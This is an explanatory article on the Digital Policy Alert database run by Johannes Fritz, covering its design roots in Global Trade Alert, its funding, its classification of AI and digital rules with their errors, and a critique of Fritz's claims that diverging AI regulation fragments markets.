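# Johannes Fritz and the Digital Policy Alert: how a public database records AI and digital regulation

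## Who built the Digital Policy Alert, and what did it take from Global Trade Alert?

The Digital Policy Alert (DPA) is a free public database of government actions that affect the digital economy. Its entries include privacy laws, competition cases against online platforms and draft rules on artificial intelligence, and the team links each one to an official document. The DPA launched in April 2021 because nobody was monitoring such laws internationally, according to the University of Zurich in *The Digital Policy Alert*. It records government actions from 2020 onward. In July 2025, it contained just over 10,000 policy changes, according to Giardini (2025) in *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*. The database covers the G20 countries, the member states of the European Union, Switzerland, six countries in Southeast Asia and eight in Africa.

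Johannes Fritz, an economist with a doctorate from the University of St.Gallen in Switzerland, runs the Digital Policy Alert (DPA) as managing director. He also trained in computational text analysis and machine learning at the University of California at Berkeley, according to his ProMarket author page. He heads the St.Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade, the non-profit that houses the database. Tommaso Giardini, the associate director, presents the database to bodies such as the United Nations' trade and development agency and writes analyses of AI rules with Fritz. The DPA inherited its working methods from its sister project, Global Trade Alert (GTA), which the trade economist Simon Evenett founded in 2009. In early 2021, Evenett and Fritz described how those methods could be applied to digital policy.

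### Global Trade Alert and the relative treatment test

Global Trade Alert began in June 2009, when many people feared that the financial crisis would push governments back to the protectionism of the 1930s. G20 leaders had promised in November 2008 to avoid this, and Global Trade Alert has paid particular attention to their governments' choices ever since. According to Global Trade Alert's *About Us*, the team has documented tens of thousands of state interventions. It follows more than 60 markets and covers trade in goods and services, foreign direct investment and labour. It records measures that open markets as well as those that close them. An expert reviews each new regulation and links to the official source so readers can check the entry.

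GTA's analysts sort these measures using what they call the relative treatment test. They ask whether a measure improves local firms' position relative to their direct foreign rivals, worsens it or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a government gives a cash grant to the country's only maker of electric bicycles. The maker can now use public money to cut its prices, which its foreign competitors cannot do. Its relative treatment has improved, so GTA counts the grant as discriminatory. A monitor who looks only at import barriers would miss the grant, because tariffs have not changed. If the government offered the same grant to every maker that sells in the country, wherever it is based, relative treatment would stay the same. A tariff cut removes an advantage that the local maker had, so GTA counts it as liberalising.

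The analyst does not have to decide whether the grant is wise or legal. GTA leaves legality to the World Trade Organization's dispute system. This makes the test narrow enough that two trained people will usually reach the same answer. The St.Gallen Endowment's *GTA Data Terms of Use* warn subscribers that reasonable experts may disagree on how to classify a measure, and that some measures will be missing or late. Classifications can also change later. In a review completed in March 2026, Global Trade Alert re-examined 2,329 interventions, some from as early as November 2008, and reclassified 2,044 of them.

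### The Endowment, its money and its neutrality

Until 2020, GTA's staff worked inside a research institute at the University of St.Gallen. On 25 November of that year, the university, Evenett and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation set up the Endowment as a separate non-profit and moved the staff into it (University of St.Gallen, *New Foundation created to take forward the work of the Global Trade Alert*, 2020). Thomas Schmidheiny became chairman, the university's rector became vice-chairman, and Fritz became chief executive. The DPA followed about five months later.

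graph.swiss, a site that reproduces entries from the Swiss commercial register, lists Schmidheiny as chairman still. It lists Evenett twice over, as a member of the board and a member of the management, so he helps to supervise an organisation that he also helps to run. His university post has changed: IMD (2024), a business school in Lausanne, announced a partnership with the Endowment in May 2024 and said that Evenett would join its faculty that August.

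The founding text in the register requires the Endowment to stay independent of every government, company, business association, civil society group and donor. The Endowment must also seek several sources of income, and it may sell services if this does not harm its independence. *Swiss Program on Capacities for Trade Policies (C4TP)*, a factsheet from SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's aid arm, describes a programme that helps developing countries with trade policy from 2021 to 2026. SECO pays the programme's whole budget of 4.5 million Swiss francs. The Endowment produces the two databases for the programme and runs workshops, and a consultancy, GFA, does the rest of the work; the factsheet does not give the split between them. The Hinrich Foundation says in *Why digital fragmentation is on the rise* that it co-sponsored a June 2022 paper by Evenett and Fritz, *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*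 (2022), which was a joint report of the two databases. In early 2026 the Digital Policy Alert (2026) team told newsletter readers that paid subscriptions and company licences would start in April.

The Schmidheiny foundation gave generously at the start, but the university's announcement does not include the amount. The St.Gallen Endowment takes donations on the DPA's website and keeps donors' details confidential. There appears to be no public list of the DPA's funders or breakdown of its income, so an outsider cannot work out how much it depends on any one of them. The independence clause is a real commitment, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

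The Endowment calls itself a neutral organisation, but its purpose complicates that claim. The World Economic Forum's *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade* gives its aim as prosperity, freedom and peace through "undistorted, cross-border economic activity in all its forms", and the register entry commits it to promoting policies that do not discriminate against international trade. On its *Partnerships* page, the Max Schmidheiny Foundation says the Endowment "counters economic nationalism" and describes itself as grounded in classical liberalism.

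So the Endowment believes that governments should treat foreign and local firms alike. This should worry users of the database less than readers of the Endowment's reports. Anyone can check an entry's summary against the official document, and a government that wants to favour its own firms can use the entries as well as anyone. The preference for open markets matters more in deciding what to record about each law, and in the advice that Evenett and Fritz draw from the data.

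### The 2021 design

*Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade* (Evenett and Fritz, 2021) is the nearest thing to a design document for the DPA. The paper is dated 27 March 2021, weeks before the launch. Evenett and Fritz had presented it at a conference on digital trade at the start of that month, and it later became a book chapter.

Evenett and Fritz complained that officials who wrote rules for the digital economy had very little to guide them. Economists have accepted ways to describe how tight a country's monetary policy is, but nothing similar existed for digital policy. Evenett and Fritz attributed this to people's incentives. Digital rules cut across many fields of law, which makes them expensive to collect. Scholars gain little from spending years collecting them when they can download other datasets. Staff at international organisations benefit more from projects that produce quick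 results, and many governments do not cooperate with the few collection efforts those organisations attempt.

They wanted a "mapping", in which analysts would use a method fixed in advance to gather the same information about each country's laws, regulations and enforcement. It would hold more detail than a list of laws but would not be an index, because reducing a country's rules to one score means assuming how much each rule matters. They thought some earlier projects had rushed to produce numbers before settling what the information was for.

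They reviewed three of those projects. One came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and another from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank. The third was the yearly report on foreign trade barriers from the United States Trade Representative, the American government's trade office.

| Inventory | Reach | Entries | Gaps that Evenett and Fritz noted |
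|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index | 37 types of measure; 44 jurisdictions, later 46 | 143 measures that took effect from 2010 to 2020 | Some entries lack a starting year; no change in Canada after 2010 |
| ECIPE, Digital Trade Estimates | 13 types of measure; 64 jurisdictions | Over 1,700 by December 2017 | Many entries name no specific law; the monitoring seemed to have stopped |
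| US Trade Representative, National Trade Estimates | 40 governments, in the reports for 2015 to 2020 | 116 | Largely the concerns of influential US companies; silent on barriers in the US itself |

Evenett and Fritz sorted the entries from all three inventories into ECIPE's 13 types and found that each gave a different picture of what governments were doing about digital trade. Rules on storing, using and moving data were the most common type in all three, but the rest of the mix varied. Competition policy made up 26 of the OECD's 143 measures but only 10 of the 116 American entries, which included 17 on limits to foreign investment and 17 on limits to accessing online content. A larger share of ECIPE's entries covered online sales and government purchasing.

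All three were what Evenett and Fritz called form-based, meaning that someone drew up a list of policy types and then collected the measures that fitted it. Such a list misses new kinds of measures. Worse, a government that wants to protect local firms can see what the monitors count and choose a measure they don't. Evenett and Fritz conceded that this objection is weaker for the American reports, since companies can complain to their government about anything.

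GTA had avoided the problem by choosing measures for what they do to foreign firms, whatever their form, and the authors proposed the same attribute-based approach for digital policy. Discrimination alone would be too little, though. A rule can treat everybody alike and still hurt a foreign company because nobody can tell how the regulator will apply it. They therefore proposed four attributes, and for each a check that would leave the analyst little room for opinion:

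- Even-handedness. The analyst applies the relative treatment test to the text of the rule and judges what would change if the government carried it out.
- Transparency. The analyst compares a regulator's procedures with an accepted checklist. For competition cases, one such list requires timely notice of an investigation, disclosure of the allegations and evidence, and an explained decision.
- International best practice. The analyst notes whether a law says that it follows a recognised international standard, or openly departs from one.
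- Engagement. The analyst notes whether foreign firms and governments can comment on a draft on the same terms as local ones.

These checks make the records consistent, but they can miss what a law actually does. A tax on online platforms with a very high turnover may name no nationality, but if all the firms of that size are foreign, an analyst can't tell from the text alone that only foreign firms will pay. A law may also cite an international standard in its preamble and depart from it in the details, and the analyst will still record the citation. The four attributes are also slanted towards what a foreign company would want to know before entering a market. Evenett and Fritz took them from the position papers and statements of those who seek to influence policymakers, and none directly measures whether a privacy law protects anyone's privacy.

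For the information on each measure they borrowed the reporter's "five Ws" and added the reliability of the source:

- What: the title, a summary, the type of instrument, the business activity and firms it covers, and, where an analyst can tell, its size and whether it harms or helps trading partners.
- Where: the territory that acted, the market affected and the trading partners involved.
- When: the dates of announcement, consultation, start and removal, and the date on which the analyst wrote the entry.
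- Why: the purpose that the government gave, any international agreement or scientific evidence it relied on, and earlier decisions that led up to the measure.
- Who: the bodies that announce the measure, carry it out and report on it.
- Reliability: the official document, the sources that led the analyst to it, and the standing of whoever collected the data.

Together these provide over 30 pieces of information about a single measure, far more than the inventories offered. The DPA uses its own fields, but its dated steps, links to official texts and tags for type of business clearly draw on these. The authors also thought the time was right for automated information gathering, Fritz's own line of work, because governments were publishing more and more of their decisions online. They still wanted a specially trained team to describe and classify what the machines found.

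### Where the trade model stops fitting

Evenett and Fritz saw two ways in which digital policy differs from trade policy, and both limit how much the DPA could copy.

Global Trade Alert has no entry for a tariff that a government never imposed, and its users don't need one. In digital markets, the absence of a law can matter a great deal. Firms and users are in a different position in a country without a data protection law, or without rules on when a platform is liable for what its users post, than in a country that has them. A complete record of digital regulation would therefore have to show where such laws are missing.

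Evenett and Fritz called the other one directional ambiguity. Few people dispute that an import quota hurts foreign sellers, but it is much harder to say whom a new privacy law hurts. It may burden a foreign company that has to change how it handles data, and it may equally burden a small local company that cannot afford the lawyers. They accepted that analysts might not always be able to say whether a digital rule shifts the balance between local and foreign firms. That is a large concession, because the verdict on relative treatment is what makes a GTA entry so useful to a trade negotiator. The DPA could easily adopt the GTA's use of official sources and expert review, but it could not count on reaching that verdict for every rule.

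Evenett and Fritz borrowed two terms from economics to describe what a policy database could collect. The stock is all policy in place today, including gaps where laws are missing, and the flow is what governments newly announce or change. They wrote that a full mapping needs both, but anyone who builds one has to decide whether to document the stock, monitor the flow or do both.

The DPA starts in 2020 and mainly records changes to rules. A strict data protection law that a country adopted in 2012 and has not amended since would not appear as a change, nor would the lack of such a law in another country. Many entries therefore suggest an active government, which may have started with strict rules or none. The team's Digital Digests, short overviews of the rules in a single country, partly cover the rules already in force.

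## What does the database count, and how does it classify a rule?

The DPA counts policy changes and events. A policy change, which the team also calls an intervention, is a government action that the team follows as a single item, such as a law, a guideline, an enforcement case or an agreement between countries. An event is one dated step in a policy change. If a parliament receives a bill in March and passes it in June, and the law takes effect the next January, the DPA records one policy change and three events. Fritz and Giardini (2025) call this a policy lifecycle approach in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook*. In the Activity Tracker, the searchable part of the website, each event has a status and each policy change has a current status.

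### How a law moves through the statuses

The European Union's AI Act has one of the longer timelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirements for high-risk AI systems* follows it through 14 events:

| Date | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the law | under deliberation |
| December 2022 to March 2024 | The Council and the Parliament took positions, struck a deal and voted (five events) | under deliberation |
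| 21 May 2024 | The Council adopted the law | adopted |
| 1 August 2024 | The law entered into force, but its duties did not apply yet | in grace period |
| February 2025 to August 2028 | Parts of the law start to apply, on six different dates | in force |

This record's title refers to high-risk systems, and the design rules for those start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for another. The record's current status is nevertheless "in force", because other parts already apply, including duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models. A company that read only the status could easily think it already had to follow the design rules.

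The team revises such dates. An older timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented AI Act including design requirement for Annex III "high-risk AI systems"* gave August 2026 and August 2027 as the start dates for the high-risk rules. The newer dates come with a link to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's package of amendments to the Act.

At least for American states, the database can label a bill "adopted" before it is law. In Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149) establishing Artificial Intelligence Council*, the status changes to "adopted" when the legislature votes on 1 June 2025, stays there when the governor signs three weeks later, and becomes "in force" on 1 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Technology (SB-11)*, about a Californian bill, ends with the legislature's vote of 13 September 2025.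 It has no event for the governor's decision, so it is not proof that California has such a law.

Two other statuses appear less often among AI rules. Analysts use "processing consultation" when a regulator has closed a public consultation. "Revoked" appears on the OECD and G20's plan to change how countries tax digital companies. The latest event on that entry is the publication of a draft treaty in October 2023, so the listing doesn't show who revoked the plan or when.

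### What an analyst fills in

Fritz and Giardini divide their taxonomy in two: the authority that acts, and the substance of what it does.

An analyst records the authority's branch of government, the type of body (such as a parliament or a central government) and its level, which ranges from subnational to multilateral agreement. A separate "implementer" field contains the country or group of countries to which the DPA attributes the change.

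To classify a rule's substance, the analyst chooses a policy area, a policy instrument and an economic activity. The area is a broad field such as data governance, competition or taxation, and Digital Policy Alert counts more than a dozen of them. The instrument is the specific kind of requirement, such as a testing requirement or a rule that firms must identify their users. The economic activity is the kind of business the rule targets, which can be as narrow as app stores or as wide as "cross-cutting". The list of instruments grows over time. In February 2025, Fritz and Giardini added one for government access to data.

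Each event also has a type and an action. When a Californian senator introduces a bill, the type is "law" and the action is "introduction". The tracker prints the two side by side, which produces odd phrases such as "declaration adoption".

That phrase belongs to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has these entries:

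| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Current status | adopted |
| Events | announcement (27 November 2019), drafting (25 June 2021), adoption (24 November 2021) |
| Event type | declaration |
| Implementers | about 200 countries and territories, listed by name |
| Policy area | Design and testing standards |
| Policy instrument | Design requirement |
| Economic activity | ML and AI development (ML is machine learning) |
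| Government branch | executive |
| Government body | other regulatory body |
| Implementation level | multilateral agreement |

Several of these labels fit badly. UNESCO is not the executive branch of a government. "Implementers" suggests that 200 governments have taken action, but UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asks member states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". "Design requirement" also sounds too firm for a non-binding text. To avoid being misled, readers can use the filter on the DPA's overview pages that separates binding policies from non-binding ones.

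The choice of policy area also leaves out most of what UNESCO's text covers. The text has eleven areas of policy action, including gender, education, health and the environment, but the DPA gives it one record, about how developers should design AI systems.

### Where to look for AI rules

In this taxonomy, AI is an economic activity, "ML and AI development". No policy area is called "AI Governance", although the Digital Policy Alert home page advertises that as one of the kinds of data on offer. Analysts file each AI rule under the policy area that suits its content, so the best way to find AI rules is to search by economic activity. Filtering by the policy area "Design and testing standards" returns UNESCO's principles, along with rules on how banks handle crypto-assets, but misses AI rules about privacy or consumer rights.

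The instruments include "Artificial Intelligence authority governance", which covers rules that set up a body to oversee AI. The analysts assigned this instrument to the advisory council created by the Texan law, which has no power to make or enforce rules. They then put the council under "Design and testing standards", although it is not a design or testing standard.

The policy area can vary between events within one law. The AI Act's timeline brings together events that have their own pages. The policy area is "Design and testing standards" in Digital Policy Alert's *Entry into force with grace period of AI Act*, but "Authorisation, registration and licensing" in its *AI Act including design requirements for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Both pages list the instrument as "Design requirement", so searching by instrument is safer here than searching by policy area.

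The team also maintains a ready-made collection, or thread, called "Regulating Artificial Intelligence". In late March 2025, Digital Policy Alert counted 1,090 policy changes across 208 countries in this thread. The UNESCO record alone accounts for about 200 of those countries, so the count does not mean that 208 countries had written AI rules.

### One law, several policy changes

A policy change is often smaller than a law. When a bill contains several kinds of requirement, the team opens a record for each. Brazil's bill no. 2338 of 2023, a general law on AI, has at least four:

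- Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill No. 2338 of 2023 regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence* covers algorithm design and technical standards, as a design requirement.
- Another record of the bill in the Digital Policy Alert covers personal data, as a data protection regulation. It includes a person's right to correct data that an AI system uses.
- Under consumer protection, the Digital Policy Alert has a record for the bill's quality of service requirement.
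- The Digital Policy Alert has one more under consumer protection for the rights of users, such as the right to contest a decision that an AI system has made about them.

A senator introduced the bill on 3 May 2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. All four entries list both events, so the database counts one bill and two parliamentary steps as four policy changes and eight events.

This helps a privacy lawyer find the data rules without reading the whole bill, but it means that counts can mislead. The database may record as many policy changes for a country with all its AI rules in one broad law as for a country with four narrow laws, and it has a single record for UNESCO's eleven areas of action. A chart of policy changes by country shows how many separate requirements the analysts saw in each country's laws, which is only loosely related to how much the country regulates.

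Splitting also creates more work, because someone has to update every copy. In Illinois, the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* covers the law's organisational requirements. Its first event, in January 2025, is the introduction of a bill on predatory lending, whose number the AI law now has. The record on the law's cybersecurity rules has the same history, but in the record on its testing rules, the analyst wrote that the AI act itself was introduced that day. The testing record also lacks an event for 1 January 2027, when the law enters into force according to the other two. The testing rules, which require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, may start on another date, or somebody may have forgotten to add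 the event.

### How large is it, and which countries does it cover?

In February 2025, Fritz and Giardini added the eight African countries: Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt, Morocco and Algeria. The tracker's introduction still omitted them in July 2026, but the expansion is visible in the records. In November 2026, for example, the DPA's list of upcoming events included the end of a consultation by Ghana's central bank on how banks manage credit risk. That entry also suggests that the team interprets "digital economy" broadly.

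Some records are about countries that the database doesn't regularly cover. Digital Policy Alert's *Chamber of Deputies passed Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems* covers Chile's AI bill from May 2024 to a vote in October 2025. Such entries are useful, but a reader can't assume that the team watches Chile as closely as Brazil.

Published figures for the size of the database differ. The University of Zurich once put it at over 3,800 policy changes. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker*, a directory entry last modified on 30 April 2026, lists 23,243 events on 12,806 policy changes. The DPA's home page gives an undated figure of "over 16,000 policy changes" since 2021. In early 2026, the DPA team promised answers from "23,000+ digital policy interventions" in a newsletter. The team uses "intervention" to mean a policy change, but that figure is close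 to the directory's count of events. The team has not published an explanation of the differences, so a quoted total needs a date and the unit it counts.

The directory's figures give an average of about 1.8 events per policy change, so most records must be much shorter than the AI Act's, with one or two events.

### Official sources and a two-step review

According to the DPA's home page, every entry is based on official sources and passes a two-step review. The handbook's summary describes a workflow that combines people and technology. On the DPA's page about itself, the team promises to "collect, classify and personally review each new regulation". None of the three explains who carries out the two review steps or what they check.

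An "official" source is one published by a public body, and it is not always the legal text. For the votes on the AI Act in March and May 2024, the analysts linked to press releases from the Parliament and the Council, which are good evidence that the votes took place but a poor guide to what the law requires. For the Act's entry into force, they linked to the regulation itself.

The review misses small errors. In each of these cases an analyst gave an event one date and wrote another in its summary:

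- The European Parliament's position on the AI Act has the date 14 June 2023, but the summary has 14 May. June is right.
- The reintroduction of the Texan bill has the date 14 March 2025, but the summary has March 2024, nine months before the bill's first introduction.
- UNESCO's decision to write its AI principles has the date 27 November 2019, but the summary has 26 November.
- In Digital Policy Alert's *BIS disclosure framework and capital standard for banks' cryptoasset exposures*, a consultation closed on 24 March 2024 by the date field and on 28 March by the summary.

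A short program that compared the two dates would have caught all four, but it would have missed the wrong adoption date for UNESCO's Recommendation. The DPA gives 24 November 2021, which was the last day of the conference, while the official text gives 23 November.

The record of the consultation on crypto-assets has a more serious problem. The consultation came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. In February 2026 the DPA still listed its status as "processing consultation". But according to *Basel Committee publishes final disclosure framework for banks' cryptoasset exposures* (2024), the committee had published the final standards on 17 July 2024, for use by 1 January 2026. The record was 19 months behind, and the deadline for applying the standards had passed. A reader can correct a wrong day by following the link to the source,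 but an old status is harder to notice because the link leads to the old consultation.

That February, Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* listed the Basel record among its results for the State of Palestine. The page had 14 events on eight policy changes, and all eight were international. A Palestinian minister had signed one of them, a memorandum with Egypt on information technology. Others appeared because the DPA had attributed them to every UN member or to groups as wide as "Developing Countries". The team does not regularly cover Palestine, so the absence of Palestinian laws from the page is not evidence that none exist.

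The same page listed UNESCO's guidelines for digital platforms twice. One entry, *Guidelines for Regulating Digital Platforms*, stopped at a second draft in February 2023 and was "under deliberation". The other, *guidelines for the governance of digital platforms*, was "adopted" in November 2023. These are a draft and the final version of one document. Global Partners Digital (2023), a group that follows internet policy, noted that UNESCO had changed "regulation" to "governance" in the title. The analysts had assigned four economic activities to the draft, including search services and app stores, and none to the final version. In July 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* still listed the draft as "under deliberation".

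These records are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. International documents may well be the weakest part of the database, because analysts can't follow their progress on a single parliament's website. The national AI records had wrong dates, but none had a status as out of date as the Basel record's.

### The 2021 plan and the database as built

The public record pages have roughly half of the information that Evenett and Fritz proposed to collect:

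| Proposed in 2021 | On the record pages |
|---|---|
| Title, summary, instrument and business activity | Yes |
| Dates of consultation, adoption, start and removal | Yes, as events |
| The public body behind the measure | Yes, by branch, body and level |
| Link to the official document | Yes |
| Purpose that the government gave | No field, though a summary may mention it |
| Markets and trading partners affected | No field |
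| Size of the measure, and who gains or loses | No field |
| International standard or treaty behind it | No field |
| Date on which the analyst wrote the entry | No field |

The missing date of entry would have shown readers how long ago somebody last looked at the Basel record. Evenett and Fritz also wanted analysts to use general classifications where possible, such as the United Nations' codes for products and services, so that researchers could connect the records to other datasets. The DPA uses its own labels, and the label "ML and AI development" has no code.

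The pages record almost nothing about the four attributes at the centre of the 2021 plan. They have no field for even-handedness, transparency or international best practice. They partly cover the fourth, engagement, by listing consultation events, which show that a government asked for comments but not whether foreign firms could comment on the same terms as local ones.

The DPA describes rules largely by their form, which Evenett and Fritz had criticised other inventories for doing. The problem is less serious in the DPA because the team can add an instrument when governments adopt a new kind of measure, as it did for government access to data. The team has not explained why it left the attributes out. A likely reason is that, as the 2021 paper warned, analysts often can't tell whom a digital rule hurts. The database therefore doesn't show which AI laws favour local companies, and a trade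 negotiator who wants to know will have to read the laws.

Some AI records have a "Concerns" field that was not in the 2021 plan. Its tags include safety, human oversight, transparency, and discrimination and bias, which are closer to what people argue about in AI policy than anything on the 2021 list. Evenett and Fritz applied the word "transparency" to regulators, but the tag refers to what a law requires of AI developers. The team has used the tags unevenly so far. They appear on one of the four records for Brazil's bill and two of the three for the Illinois law.

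## What has Fritz concluded about AI rules, and does the evidence support him?

Fritz thinks governments agree on what AI rules should achieve but write national rules that do not fit together. In an article for ProMarket, Fritz and Giardini warned that this could split the global AI market into regional blocks, because firms that cannot afford to follow every country's rules will leave some countries out. They want regulatory interoperability, which means linking national rules so that a firm can comply across borders while the rules stay different. They consider a single global rulebook neither realistic nor desirable. They have good evidence that AI rules diverge, but their evidence that this drives firms out of markets is weak, because most of the exits they list had other causes.

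### The 2022 count of digital rules

Fritz first made the argument about digital rules in general. In *The perils of unilateralism*, Evenett and Fritz summarised their June 2022 report, which used over 15,000 government measures from the DPA and GTA, on subjects ranging from rare-earth mining to online platforms. Only 1,731 of these were legal and regulatory steps that G20 and European governments had taken since the start of 2020. Of those steps, 55% had led to state action and 41% were still pending. Regulatory developments tripled from 71 in the first quarter of 2020 to 217 in the first quarter of 2022, which Evenett and Fritz called "regulatory overdrive".

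Some of that rise may come from how the DPA monitored regulation. It launched in April 2021, so its analysts had to reconstruct early 2020 about a year later and could easily have missed small measures that daily checks would have caught. The totals give some support for this. A steady rise from 71 to 217 over nine quarters would add up to about 1,300 developments, or about 1,530 with a tenth quarter. If the 1,731 steps are the same kind of item, the quarterly count must have jumped early and then levelled off or fallen. Incomplete records for the first months would produce that pattern, but so would a real burst of lawmaking later in 2020. In either case, the pattern fits poorly with the claim that regulation was "accelerating".

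A count can also treat a broad law the same as a minor guideline, and it cannot show whether rules diverge. If twenty countries copied the same privacy law, the count would rise by at least twenty while their rules became more alike. The 2022 report had better evidence of split markets in GTA's trade data, which showed that a third of world trade in digital economy goods faced barriers to market access. But that figure covers goods such as hardware, so it is weak evidence about the effect of privacy or content rules.

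Later counts need the same care. Digital Watch's *The State of Digital Fragmentation* (2023), a machine-made summary of a DPA session at a UN trade conference, quotes a speaker as saying that the DPA recorded 35 regulatory initiatives in 2020 and 274 by November 2023. The 2022 report counted 71 developments in one quarter of 2020 alone, so either the speaker's figures cover something narrower or the summary is wrong.

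*Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) reported over 600 AI policy developments since 2021. Two months later, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reported over 600 since January 2023. Both can be true if most of the records are recent, but the first figure suggests about 15 developments a month and the second more than 30.

### Eleven rulebooks, paragraph by paragraph

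For the 2024 AI study, which measured divergence directly, Fritz and Giardini's team read 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions: the United States, the EU, China, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Argentina. They went paragraph by paragraph and tagged every provision with the kind of requirement it contained, such as a duty to label AI-generated content. The tags made it possible to describe rules from different legal traditions in the same terms. The ProMarket article mentions 70 requirements and the June 2024 report 74, while *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) refers to 80 "regulatory tools".

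The team then matched each requirement to one of the five OECD AI Principles, a set of broad goals that 47 governments had endorsed. This let them calculate what share of a jurisdiction's requirements served each goal:

| OECD principle | Share of requirements |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Over 40% in the EU, over 30% in the US |
| Human rights and fairness | Over 30% in China, the highest anywhere; 15% in the EU |
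| Robustness and safety | About 20% across jurisdictions |
| Transparency and explainability | Over 25% outside China, the EU and the US |
| Inclusive growth | Slightly over 10% in the US, the highest anywhere |

Fritz and Giardini describe three layers of divergence, and use China and the EU to illustrate them:

- Governments give the principles different priority. China puts most weight on fairness and the EU on accountability.
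- They use different requirements for the same principle. For fairness, both China and the EU require non-discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight.
- They write the same requirement differently. On non-discrimination, China tells providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory output, and tells providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and makes providers of high-risk systems guard against biased training data.

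Digital Policy Alert (2024) counted 744 uses of the 74 requirements across the seven jurisdictions. Only data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation appeared in all seven. Over a third of the requirements appeared in just one or two.

This is strong evidence that the texts differ, and anyone who doubts a tag can check it against the law. But the amount of divergence depends on how finely the team divided the categories. Everybody agrees on five principles, while few of the 74 requirements are common to all, and a list of several hundred might have none in common.

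The shares are harder to interpret. Suppose a law has ten requirements and three concern fairness. If parliament adds five duties about record-keeping, the share for fairness falls from 30% to 20%, although nobody has lost any protection. The EU's 15% could contain as many fairness requirements as China's 30% if the EU's rulebook has twice as many requirements. A share measures how lawmakers divided up the text, and it counts a ban the same as a filing duty. It also leaves out protections in other laws, such as general rules against discrimination at work.

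Matching rules to principles also involves judgement. The OECD principle that includes fairness also covers the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. China's rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and the team's description of China's approach suggests they might have tagged that requirement as content moderation and filed it under this principle. If so, part of China's high score for fairness reflects control over speech. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a rival taxonomy that compares AI laws by traits such as coverage, timing and enforcement. A firm deciding whether to enter a country would probably learn more from those traits than from shares.

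### Do diverging rules push firms out?

Rules split the market only if they cost firms so much that some leave or never enter. Different rules do not have to conflict, since a company can prevent price discrimination in China and check its training data in Europe if it can pay for both. Fritz and Giardini's best example of the cost is incident notification. Countries differ on how quickly a firm must report harm caused by an AI system, what the report must contain and who must receive it. Brazil and the EU were adding AI reports to those that cybersecurity and data protection laws already required, so a firm might have to send several reports in each market while it is still fixing the fault.

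The authors did not measure how much this costs or how many firms have left a market because of it. They cited Meta, Apple and OpenAI as examples, but those cases now support their argument less well than they did at the time.

Meta delayed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024 because the Irish data protection regulator had asked it to pause training on Europeans' public posts. It launched a text-only version there in March 2025. Apple kept its AI features out of the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, and released them on European iPhones at the end of March 2025. Users lost most of a year of access. But neither company kept its AI features out permanently, and neither was reacting to the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply.

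OpenAI had never officially offered ChatGPT in China. In July 2024, it began blocking developers there who had been accessing its models anyway, and it did not cite a new Chinese rule.

The remaining case, Apple's removal of generative AI apps from its Chinese store, did follow new AI rules, but the obstacle was China's strict approval requirement. Even if every other country had copied that rule word for word, a foreign app would still have needed China's approval.

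All of these companies are very large, but Fritz and Giardini expect small firms to suffer most. This is plausible but hard to test, because a start-up that decides not to sell in Brazil usually doesn't announce it. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* also links the EU's recent loosening of its AI rules to the harm that rigid compliance could do to small firms, though the problem there is more the burden of the rules than the differences between them.

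In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model how firms respond to regulation. A firm can comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity to a laxer country and keep serving customers in the strict one. Google took the third option when it scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then showed the results to Europeans, so the difference in rules helped it. Lancieri and his co-authors think such evasion is fairly rare, and that firms withdraw when rules are very onerous and evasion costs too much. On their account, differences between countries' rules would seldom be enough on their own to make a firm withdraw.

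### What became of the rulebooks

The study covers AI rules as they stood in spring 2024, when the texts from Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea were still proposals. The team coded these proposals the same way as laws already in force, and some never became law.

Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) recalls that the Canadian government had presented the bill partly as a way to stay interoperable with foreign markets. South Korea passed its law, which took effect in January 2026. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, the best-known American text of the period. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* contrasts the deregulation that followed with the EU's stricter duties. The EU kept its AI Act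 but amended it through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed important deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

The exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but the larger change is in how governments' rules differ. In 2024 Fritz and Giardini described governments "regulating Artificial Intelligence at full speed", each in its own way. Since then, the widest gap has opened between governments that keep detailed rules and a US government that wants few.

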